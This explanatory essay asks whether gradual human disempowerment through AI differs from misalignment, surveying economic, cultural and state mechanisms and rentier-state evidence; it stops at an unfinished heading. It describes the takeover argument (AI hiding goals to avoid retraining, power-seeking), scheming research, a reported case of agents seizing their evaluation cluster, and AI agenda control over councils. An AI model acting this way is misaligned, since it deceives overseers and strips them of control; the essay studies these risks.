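# Is human disempowerment through AI a separate risk or a form of misalignment?

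## What is the disagreement about?

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental, eventually irreversible loss of human influence as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in the economy, in culture and in the state. The term dates from a paper of January 2025, and by October 2026 CBS News had explained it to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Before the paper, writers on catastrophic risk from AI had mostly worried about deliberate misuse and about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Researchers now dispute whether gradual disempowerment is a separate risk or only a slow form of misalignment. If it is misalignment, learning to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend will remove most of the danger, but if it is a separate risk, people could lose control even after researchers have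 learned to do so.

A city could run its budget on AI. One system would forecast revenue and draft the spending plan, another would check the draft against the law and past accounts, and others would place orders and pay contractors. The elected council would receive the plan, hold a hearing and sign it. Cities already use AI for the early steps. *ChatGPT helps prepare this mayor's talking points* (The Star, 2025) reports that a chatbot helped draft a $5.6 billion budget for San José, California. In Olympia, Washington, a contractor used AI to draft recommendations for the city's decision-makers, according to Government Technology. The Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlight Budgeting* (2026) advises cities to stop about there and leave budget priorities to elected officials and finance staff. The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates plans to go much further and deliver half of government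 services within two years through AI agents, which are systems that act with limited supervision (*Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, The National, 2026).

In the imagined city, the streets are clean, the books balance, and the software may well write better budgets than the old finance office did. The council can still send a draft back, but suppose it has not altered a line in six years, nobody on its staff could write a rival draft, and it chooses only among options the system has selected. Has anything gone wrong? In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux uses the term "agenda control" for this selection of options, in which the AI casts no vote but people never learn what it left out.

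If that is a fault, it could lie in the AI, which may have learned to write budgets that get passed rather than budgets that serve the city. Or every system may be doing exactly what the finance department asked, in which case the fault lies in how the city arranged its affairs or in pressure from neighbouring cities that cut costs the same way.

### The two positions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that introduced the term, that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation, and that this need shrinks as AI takes over the work. As companies, governments and individuals follow their own local incentives, society can drift away from what people want, even if no AI schemes for power and each system does what its instructions specify. They conclude that methods of aligning individual AI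 systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent this, and that the resulting loss of human influence would be global and permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction.

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that year in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds the idea useful but doubts that it identifies an important separate risk. He thinks the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, where a small group of people holds most power, so some humans remain in control. He argues that ordinary citizens may well lose their influence over the state once nobody needs their work, but that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies have strong reasons not to give up power. If AI systems are aligned, these people will also have truthful advisers to warn them. Other critics add that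 removing the last people from decisions would require an AI that is misaligned or resists correction.

Davidson disagrees with Kulveit's group less than this suggests. He accepts that markets, politics and culture could strip most people of influence without anybody plotting it. But he doubts that the process would go on to disempower everyone, including the owners and rulers, if AI systems faithfully served them.

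### Aligned with whom?

*Alignment* is the degree to which a system's behaviour fits what some person or group wants, so the word means little unless one specifies whose wants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends to pursue, and as developer-aligned if that party is its developer. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and they apply it to economies and states as well as to AI. The city's budget system, for example, might fit its developer's wants perfectly, fit the council's fairly well, and not reflect what the residents would have chosen.

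Much of the dispute can depend on how "aligned" is defined. If it means fitting what humanity as a whole wants, an aligned system could hardly help to cause a catastrophe that humanity did not want, and the critics are right by definition. If it means following the developer's specification, it is almost trivially true that aligned systems can harm people whom the specification left out, which makes Kulveit and colleagues right just as easily. The question worth arguing about falls between these definitions: what happens if AI systems faithfully serve the particular people and organisations that use them?

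An AI system's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Researchers say a system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its principal wants, even if it fails through ignorance or bad luck. The simplest case is *single-single alignment*, in which one AI system is intent-aligned with one human principal. If a city gave every councillor and every resident such a system, it would still have to settle whose wishes prevail when they conflict.

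*Corrigibility* means that a system lets people correct it, redirect it or shut it down. It can make up for a lack of alignment, since people can correct a system with the wrong goals before it does lasting harm. Corrigibility also depends on who does the correcting. A budget system might accept changes from its vendor but refuse them from the council. Uuk and colleagues, who focus on the developer's control, hold that developer-alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, because safety measures may restrain even a misaligned system.

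*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, a mayor may be in control of a budget while the residents are not. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the arrangements they relied on to get what they wanted.

*Power-seeking* means acting to gain resources or influence beyond what the principal has authorised. The budget system would be seeking power if it hid money in an account so that it could rent itself more computers. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize control against the will of the people who held it.

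The city council gives its decisions away without anyone seizing them. This is *delegation* as long as the council can take a decision back, and *handover* once it cannot. A council can keep every legal right to reject the budget and still have handed it over, if it has lost the staff, records and skill to replace it. Handover is not catastrophic by definition, and Davidson thinks that withholding control from aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

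AI companies already delegate much of their own research to AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide AI research into execution, review and decision-making. Agents now do most of the execution. At the developer Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. People still make the important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues count the "Handoff" as complete when no person remains in the loop. Even that would still be delegation as long as somebody could stop the agents and do the work another way. Pistillo and colleagues are worried about misalignment, because a company might unknowingly give its research to a misaligned agent, which could then shape its successors.

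### The standard account of misalignment

That fear rests on an argument that predates this dispute. Nick Bostrom set out its core in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra took it up in 2021 and 2022. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) sketches the argument for philosophers but doubts parts of it.

The misalignment scenario begins with mistaken goals. Developers want systems that they can direct at a goal, or training may produce such systems unintentionally, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that the goal is a desirable one. The system then seeks power. Money, technology and influence help an agent achieve almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them, and no obvious reason to stop, because having more usually helps more. It also has a reason to hide its goal. Developers who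 noticed the wrong goal would retrain the system or shut it down, so it does better by behaving well for as long as they can do so. Carlsmith's long report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this possibility. The last step is takeover, which happens when one system, or many acting together, can win a contest with the people in charge.

Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence for these steps by grading 19 empirical studies of AI models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", which is a judgment of the studies' quality, not a probability. Their main criticism was that results from artificial settings may not carry over to real use. They considered only power-seeking systems and left out "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate under competitive pressure until they can no longer oversee what they have delegated. Their grades therefore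 apply to takeover and hardly at all to the city.

Some later incidents look less artificial. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discusses one in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. He thinks the agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not treat people as obstacles to overcome.

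An ambiguity in the word "misalignment" still weakens the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that most definitions call an AI misaligned if its goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable. This alone does not imply that the AI would disempower anybody. The argument needs a much stronger form of misalignment, such as an agent that gives far too little weight to the harm of human disempowerment, or values some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighs that harm. A budget system that flatters the council is misaligned with the council in the weak sense but not in the strong one. So the statement that gradual disempowerment "relies on misalignment" could mean that it requires the strong form or only the weak one.

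### Four senses of "distinct"

The word "distinct" is just as ambiguous. One risk can be distinct from another because it has a different cause, outcome or remedy, or because it is important enough to deserve people who work only on it. A risk can be distinct in one of these senses without being distinct in the others.

Lung cancer, for example, can be caused by smoking or by radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. These causes are unrelated, but they lead to the same disease, and doctors treat it in much the same way. Prevention differs, since householders reduce radon by sealing and ventilating the cellar. Yet most radon deaths occur among smokers, because each exposure makes the other more harmful, so a campaign that got everyone to quit smoking would also prevent most radon deaths. A geologist and a cancer specialist could therefore agree on all the facts and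 still disagree about whether radon is a separate risk. Whether a health ministry should employ radon inspectors depends largely on how many radon deaths would remain if everyone quit smoking, which can't be determined by studying the causes alone.

Those who think gradual disempowerment has a different cause from misalignment argue that people can lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Davidson accepts this for cases where a few people end up on top, and calls the mechanism very different from a deliberate power grab, but he resists it for cases where everyone loses control.

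The outcome depends on whether any humans keep power. If none do, the result is one that theorists of takeover already fear. Bales calls it disenfranchisement, meaning that humans no longer have a say in the decisions that shape civilisation. Even the whims of a single human dictator would count as a say. If a few people keep power, humanity as a species keeps its influence, but nearly all of its members lose theirs. Alignment could make this second outcome more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that the people in control of a fully aligned artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would have unparalleled power. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, treats the two outcomes as one because humans in general lose their primacy in both.

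Kulveit and colleagues call for things that research on individual AI systems does not provide, such as measures of human influence over the economy and limits on AI ownership of assets. Davidson would leave much of this for later, arguing that people can watch a slow process unfold and will have better AI to help them respond. He argues against giving the subject priority because he guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power despite researchers having solved technical alignment. He made this guess after a couple of days with the paper and gives no calculation, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no probability of their own.

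## How could people lose control if no AI tries to take it?

Davidson's odds are a response to an argument that is more about institutions than about AI. Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do, and what would happen if these institutions could run without people. They use "aligned" to describe institutions as well as AI systems, so they can hold that every AI system might be intent-aligned with its user while the institutions that use AI give people less and less of what they want.

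### Six claims

The argument has six steps. Some describe the world as it is, and others predict what AI will do to it.

1. Large systems such as governments and economies broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. This is an empirical claim, and a matter of degree.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought. This is also empirical, but hard to test, since no state or economy has ever run without people.
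3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. This is a prediction.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. The rewards exist today, but the effect of AI on them is a prediction.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. History offers plenty of examples, and the prediction is that AI could strengthen the pattern.
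6. If the systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This is a prediction too, and the boldest of them.

The argument depends most on the *implicit alignment of institutions*, which is their tendency to serve people because they need human labour, taxes, soldiers and consent. For example, a government that needs engineers will build schools even if it doesn't care about children's welfare. Explicit control depends partly on the same need, since strikes work only when the employer can't replace the strikers, and boycotts work only when the boycotters have money to withhold.

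Someone could accept all this about the past and still doubt that institutions will abandon people once they no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues rely on history, economics and analogy, and have no experiment that would settle the question. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Position* (2025), the version published at a machine-learning conference that July, is a position paper, which argues for a view. Guesses about the outcome vary widely. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, wrote in 2024 that he saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction.

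### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how an economy can serve people without anybody steering it to that end. A person in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee almost anywhere because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, mostly without caring who drinks it. The drinker can pay them because somebody pays her for her own work. People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and donations, but ordinary earning and spending shape it far more.

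Two American figures give a sense of how much of the economy consists of people working for other people. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and labour's share of GDP at about 60%, and they say labour's share has held at that level for over a century. Official figures are now a little lower. In *Shares of gross domestic product*, from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, consumer spending is 67.8% in the first quarter of 2024. In FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, the series that Kulveit's group used, labour's share is 56.8% in 2023, down from 60.6% in 2020 and 63% to 64% in the early 1950s. "About 60%" leaves out this noticeable decline, and the series starts in 1950, so it can't by itself establish a century of stability.

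Workers received 52.9% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). FRED's *Business Sector* shows the share falling again in the third quarter in the slightly wider business sector. These measures leave out government and non-profit institutions, so the difference between 52.9% and 60% does not show a sudden drop. The record low also does not show that AI is pushing workers out. The share has been falling for decades, for reasons that include weaker unions and globalisation, according to GDN Online.

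Consumer spending's share of GDP can also fall and recover. According to FRED, the American share fell from 81.8% in 1932 to below 54% in 1942, when the government was buying for a war, and it later rose again. People were buying a much smaller share of what the economy produced, but the country still badly needed them as workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a fall that people could not reverse, because they would no longer have anything the economy needed.

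Earlier machines such as the calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what was worth calculating, whereas AI systems increasingly do both. If they become better than people at nearly all mental work, displaced workers will have no harder job to move up to. AI may also take over decisions about whom to hire, where to invest and which supplier to use, so people would lose influence over production as well as wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, a few years of rising wages would not be evidence against the argument, which makes it harder to test early.

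Competition pushes companies to hand decisions over to AI. Suppose two freight companies use the same AI to plan routes and set prices, but one requires a manager to approve each decision. That company will be slower and more expensive, and may lose its customers to the other. The company that trusts its AI can also grow faster, because it can copy software onto more computers instead of spending years training dispatchers. It doesn't have to pay the software a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. Students who expect AI to do the dispatching will train for something else. After a decade, a company that wanted human dispatchers back might not find any, and would then be unable to take back the decisions it had delegated.

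An economy of this kind can still find customers when people have no wages to spend, because companies can buy from each other. A mine could sell ore to a steelmaker that supplies a factory that builds mining robots. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because the deals go through faster. Eventually they form a closed loop, and nothing in their production or sales gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

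*Relative disempowerment* means that people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of what happens. They might live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while most investment went into computing centres that served other computing centres. The usual statistics could still look good. American consumers spent at an annual rate of about $22 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, and that total could double while shrinking to a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, because humanity could no longer choose how to use its resources.

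*Absolute disempowerment* means that people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. In the economy, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Landowners would earn more from data centres than from wheat, so the price of bread would rise. If enough farmland were converted, suppliers would stop maintaining the mills and lorries that bread depends on. Because AI would make mental work cheap, entertainment such as custom-made films might be nearly free even for families who could not afford food.

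### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues define culture to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and treat it as something that evolves. Ideas compete, and until now they could spread only through people. This favoured useful ideas such as recipes and currency, because the communities that adopted them tended to do well. It also limited the damage from bad ideas, because although an idea that exploits its followers can last for centuries, one that destroys them leaves no one to spread it.

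AI could remove that limit. If AI systems write most stories, recommend them, summarise them and learn from them, then ideas will spread partly according to how well they suit AI. Kulveit's group give an early example, Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. The harm was small, as Kulveit's group admit. The example is also weaker than it looks, because Sydney spread mostly through people who found it fascinating, and it remains unclear whether such a pattern could spread without them.

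People will probably bring AI into their culture willingly because it offers things hardly anyone has, such as a friend with unlimited patience, or a private tutor and a therapist on call. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it will miss more. Societies do learn to handle new media, as most people have learned to recognise spam email, but this took years, and AI could produce subtler kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. Speed is a danger even if AI only offers what people enjoy, because a system that tests millions of variations on an audience will find the most addictive ones.

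In the relative version, human culture flourishes but has little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have more tools and a wider audience than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live. They grant that this outcome is not obviously bad in itself. In the absolute version, people can't understand the culture around them, and it harms them. Rival networks of AI systems might use people as a resource in conflicts that those people barely understand. AI systems could also sustain an ideology hostile to humans after it had ruined its human followers.

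If an institution is aligned when it gives people what they want, culture is hard to assess because it also shapes what they want. People who grow up with AI companions may prefer them to human friends, and a culture full of AI companions would then fit their wants. Kulveit and colleagues wrote of implicit alignment with "human interests" in their January abstract, but changed this to "human preferences" in the conference abstract. Interests and preferences can differ, since the companions might satisfy every preference and still be bad for people. The group answers that even if culture largely determines what people prefer, researchers can still study how it affects their welfare. That seems right, but somebody has to decide what counts as welfare, and the people concerned may disagree.

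### The state

States need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schooling and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who have families in the city and may refuse to fire on a crowd. The argument also applies to smaller matters, such as an official who uses her discretion when a rule would produce an absurd result.

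AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI companies produced most of the wealth, they would pay most of the tax, and a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education and health. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for police and soldiers, and might let a government stop a protest before it began. AI could also draft and interpret laws until no citizen could follow them without an AI to explain them.

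Governments would have good reasons to adopt all this. A country that relies on human analysts and soldiers may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and AI administrators work around the clock for less money. Rulers have another reason, because AI officials, if successfully controlled, don't take bribes, build their own following or object on grounds of conscience.

In this last case intent alignment is part of the problem. A police system that is fully intent-aligned with the interior minister will carry out an order that a human officer might have refused. The better the system is aligned with the minister, the less the minister depends on other people's consent. This is probably the clearest example of disempowerment with a cause other than misalignment, since the AI does exactly what its principal wants. But the minister is human and gains power, so the example supports a loss of influence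 for most people more directly than a loss for everyone.

Relative disempowerment under such a state could be pleasant. Crime and petty corruption would fall, services would improve, and elections would continue. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant, and neither they nor the voters would have much effect on the result. The city council in the earlier example was already roughly at this point with its budget. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat citizens as a nuisance or a security risk. People could face rules they didn't understand, and the state could have anticipated every means of protest available to them.

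### Why the institutions might not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues think that when one institution fails, its connections to others could spread the damage as easily as help repair it. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but influence also runs the other way. Governments can regulate tobacco companies, yet for decades the tobacco industry used its money to sway governments and public attitudes. If AI makes companies richer but not households, the companies will have more to spend on lobbying for policies that favour AI, and those policies will make them richer still. One institution is also unlikely to stay healthy while the others fail, because they all have the same incentive to replace people with AI. A bank, a ministry and a film studio can each save money this way without coordinating with the others.

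Fixing one institution can also put more strain on another. Kulveit and colleagues call this a "shifted burden", and their main example is redistribution by the state. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year. Workers earn 60 and pay 20 in tax, which leaves them 40 to live on. Owners earn the other 40 and pay 10. The state has 30 to spend on public services, two thirds of it from workers, and a general strike would ruin the state.

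Now AI takes over the work. Output doubles to 200, all of it goes to the owners of AI companies, and wages disappear. The government taxes the owners 70, gives 40 to the former workers and spends 30 on services as before. By the usual measures, this repairs the damage, because every household has as much to live on as it used to and schools and hospitals have the same budget.

The balance of power has nevertheless reversed. The former workers produce nothing and pay no tax, so the state loses nothing if they stop cooperating. If the state stops paying them, it saves 40 and they lose everything they live on. Redistribution has replaced their wages but not the leverage they had as workers. They now depend on the state's goodwill, at a time when AI may also be weakening their other means of influencing it.

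This doesn't prove that the payments would stop. Pensioners already live largely on transfers, and governments don't usually cut them off. But pensioners vote, and their working children expect pensions of their own, so other people's usefulness gives them some protection. A more reassuring example would be a state that kept paying its people for generations when hardly any of them were useful to it. Giving citizens shares in AI companies instead of payments might help, but they would still need the state to enforce their ownership.

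The burden can also shift in other directions. A state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens also gains power over what they read and say. Strengthening democracy would give citizens more control over the state, but if AI has already distorted the culture that shapes their opinions, their votes will pass that distortion on to the state.

### How far has delegation gone?

Pistillo and colleagues found that AI agents already do most of the research work at the companies that build them. Some governments, such as the Emirates', plan to follow. Such facts measure how much work people delegate, but they are weak evidence of lost control. Imagine two software companies whose AI writes nine tenths of the code. One still has engineers who understand the product and could, with some difficulty, go back to writing it themselves. The other dismissed its engineers years ago, and nobody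 left can read the code. The statistic is the same for both, but only the second has handed over control. Some of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, have the same limitation. It would be more informative to test whether an organisation could manage without its AI for a month, as hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail.

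### Everyone, or nearly everyone?

The argument explains quite well how people who live by their work could lose influence, but some people's influence has never depended on their work. An heiress may own a large part of a company without ever having worked there or understanding what it makes. The company pays her dividends because she owns the shares and the courts will enforce her claim. If AI replaces every employee, she loses no income from work, and her dividends may well go up. A president who commands an automated army is in a similar position. Critics focus most on this gap, since Kulveit and colleagues show how human participation could fall but say less about why all humans, including owners and rulers, would lose influence.

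One reason they give is that AI systems may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee, and some might in effect own themselves. Another is that property is less secure than it looks in times of rapid growth. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were also people, and plenty of shareholders today don't know what their companies are doing, yet still receive the profits and can spend them as they like.

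Competition alone doesn't explain how people in general could lose control. An owner who insists on checking her AI will fall behind one who doesn't, but her influence then passes to another person. For owners to lose their influence along with everyone else, something further has to happen. Their AI managers might stop acting on their behalf, or the state might stop protecting their shares. Or companies with no human owners to pay might outgrow the companies they own until their fortunes bought very little.

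## Were institutions already escaping human control before AI?

Large organisations were taking decisions away from ordinary people long before AI. A century ago, the sociologist Max Weber wrote that a political master faces his trained officials as a dilettante faces experts. A city council that approves a budget it could not have written is in much the same position. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter objected that power has long been moving from people to bureaucracies and corporations, and that AI would continue that process.

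The commenter disputes the claim that governments and economies broadly produce what people want. He or she thinks people benefited from these systems even though the systems were poorly aligned with what the public wanted. If companies raised living standards because they were aligned with the public, AI threatens an arrangement that works. But if they did so as a by-product of pursuing profit, the misalignment predates AI, which only makes it more dangerous.

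Kulveit and colleagues concede some of this in a footnote, where they say they do not mean that existing systems fully satisfy human preferences or that these systems are just. They claim only that some alignment exists and that AI puts it at risk, which leaves open how much alignment there is to lose.

Ordinary Americans may have less control over their government than civics lessons suggest. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002 with what different groups wanted. When a majority of citizens disagreed with the rich or with organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other political scientists dispute what this means, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get their way regardless. The study also covers only two decades, so it can't show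 that people have been losing power over generations. During the two centuries in which bureaucracies and corporations grew large, many countries also gave workers and women the vote. People gained a formal say over institutions while those institutions came to control more of their lives, and it is hard to say which change was bigger.

### When a target stops tracking welfare

The commenter is describing a kind of misalignment called over-optimisation. An organisation picks a measure that correlates with what people want, then pursues it so hard that the measure keeps improving while people's lives get worse. The commenter's example is an economy that maximises GDP and ignores how wealth is distributed.

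In a country of ten households that each earn 10, GDP is 100. The finance ministry builds a railway, which raises every household's income to 12 and GDP to 120. The ministry reasonably concludes that GDP is a good guide to welfare. Later it finds a reform that would raise GDP to 200, but one household would earn 150 and the other nine would share 50, leaving each of them with less than half of their current income. A ministry that looked only at GDP would still adopt the reform, because it adds four times as much to GDP as the railway did.

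Most ordinary policies that raise GDP also help people, but the policy that raises it the most is more likely to do so by sacrificing something GDP doesn't measure. A ministry that compares a dozen proposals may never find such a policy, but one that can search through millions probably will. AI could therefore do harm by pursuing an existing target more competently. Kulveit and colleagues also expect this where systems already reward bad outcomes.

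The commenter calls this misalignment and therefore doubts that gradual disempowerment is a distinct risk. But in the example, the ministry is misaligned with the households. The AI that finds the reform may be perfectly intent-aligned with the ministry, and a better-aligned AI would find it sooner. If over-optimisation by institutions is the main problem, aligning each AI system with its principal won't solve it, so the example supports Kulveit and colleagues more than the objection.

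### Officials who bend the rules

Earlier ministries rarely pushed a target this far, partly because they searched less thoroughly and partly because their own employees had to carry out the plan. In the online discussion, the reply to the objection was that bureaucracies and corporations have always needed people to run them, and AI removes that need. Institutions had to keep at least some of those people healthy and content, which gave them bargaining power. Institutions were also limited to actions that people could think of and staff were willing to carry out. The commenter agreed and added other limits, such as whistleblowers, human directors and employees' fear of prosecution.

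Kulveit and colleagues explain part of this with the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of "street-level bureaucrats", officials such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers who deal directly with the public. Lipsky observed that their everyday choices largely determine how a policy works in practice. Under one rule, an unemployed man might lose his benefit if he misses an appointment, but a welfare officer who learns that he was in hospital might write down a different date. Her supervisor can't listen to every conversation, and if thousands of officers make the same exception, the rule in force is kinder than the one the ministry wrote. Software would apply the written rule to everybody unless whoever configured it allowed for exceptions.

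Discretion can also do harm. Lipsky described overworked officials who ration their help and favour the easy cases, and a prejudiced police officer has discretion too. An AI clerk might well be fairer on an ordinary day. The stronger argument for human staff concerns extreme orders, because a government that wants to starve a province or shoot into a crowd needs many people to take part.

Such people do sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. But in May 1989, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, the Chinese government jailed him and found officers who would. Officials and soldiers have carried out many of the worst crimes in history without much resistance, so their consciences are a weak safeguard. It still matters that a government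 can't count on their obedience as it could on an intent-aligned army's.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. These states control people largely through the threat of punishment, and nobody can threaten an AI into compliance or inspire it to loyalty and sacrifice. Many such states also justify their rule by delivering economic growth, and will have trouble if AI leaves many citizens redundant and disaffected. The point about threats holds only if the AI isn't aligned with the regime, since an aligned AI would try to do what the rulers want without being threatened. The point about redundant citizens is stronger, but it depends on what they could still do to a government that no longer needed them.

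### Do states neglect people they do not need?

A *rentier state* lives mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens' work. It still needs people to run it, as every state so far has. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as a partial precedent for AI, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison in an argument they call "The Intelligence Curse", after the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries. According to the summary in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), rulers who get their wealth from natural resources have less reason to provide education, infrastructure or freedom. AI could make every industry resemble oil extraction, because anyone with capital could rent AI workers and produce wealth without human labour.

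*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) is the best-known test of the oil half of this argument. Ross used yearly data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and measured oil dependence by fuel exports as a share of GDP. States that depended more on oil were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other factors. He found the same pattern outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities.

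Ross also found at least limited support for three explanations of why oil hinders democracy. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low and hand out favours, which dampened demands for democracy. They could spend more on internal security. And growth based on oil did not bring the social changes, such as better education, that tend to go with democratic government. All three resemble what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI.

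Comparing countries with each other can mislead, however. Kuwait exports far more oil than Ireland and is far less democratic, but oil didn't make it a monarchy, because one family had ruled it for generations before it first exported oil in 1946. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared countries with their own pasts. They used data going back as far as 1800 to observe countries before and after they came to rely on oil or minerals, and estimated how those countries would have developed without that reliance. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many versions of their analysis suggested that resources helped democracy. Their earlier working paper (2009) had reported that rising dependence was not associated with weaker democracies or less complete transitions from authoritarian rule.

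Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined these data and concluded that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find that oil has clearly made it harder for authoritarian countries to become democratic since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries gaining control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit. Haber and Menaldo assumed that oil had the same effect for two hundred years, so they mixed a long period when governments got little of the money with a short one when they got most of it.

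The resource curse is still disputed. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner consider whether it exists only at certain times, such as after the 1970s price rise, or only in certain places. Resource revenues helped the United States and Canada industrialise, and both stayed democratic. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

Together, these studies make it fairly plausible that an authoritarian government lasts longer if it has a large income that its citizens do not produce. They give much less reason to expect such income to break down an established democracy, so Kuwait's history may be a poor guide to the future of democracies. Norway, for example, has pumped oil since 1971 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world.

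Oil states haven't generally let their citizens go hungry, either. The Gulf monarchies have provided public jobs, subsidies and free health care for two generations while allowing little political participation. This looks like relative disempowerment, and it is a reassuring precedent for redistribution. But the Gulf also complicates the idea that institutions look after the people they need. Its economies depend on migrant workers, who do most of the building and cleaning but are treated far worse than citizens. One reason may be that employers can easily replace any particular migrant, while rulers can't replace their citizens and have to worry about a revolt. If rulers keep providing benefits because they fear revolt, automated policing would threaten those benefits more than automated work would.

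Oil is also a poor stand-in for AI because it replaces only the taxes a state gets from its people. A state can pay soldiers with oil money, but they can still refuse to shoot. AI could replace soldiers, tax inspectors and engineers as well as taxpayers, so its effect could be much larger than anything in these data.

But a government might not get the money. An oil company has to bargain with whoever controls the oilfield. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies instead present themselves as offering a resource that any country can "grow", and that this can hide how they extract resources from their customers. A country that rents its AI from abroad could lose the income tax of the workers it replaces and collect little from the company that replaced them. It would then resemble an oil exporter before the 1970s. Its government would be poor, would still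 depend on its citizens, and would possibly depend heavily on a foreign supplier too. The rentier comparison fits best where AI companies pay most of their taxes, which for now is mainly the United States and China.

### Would people fight back?

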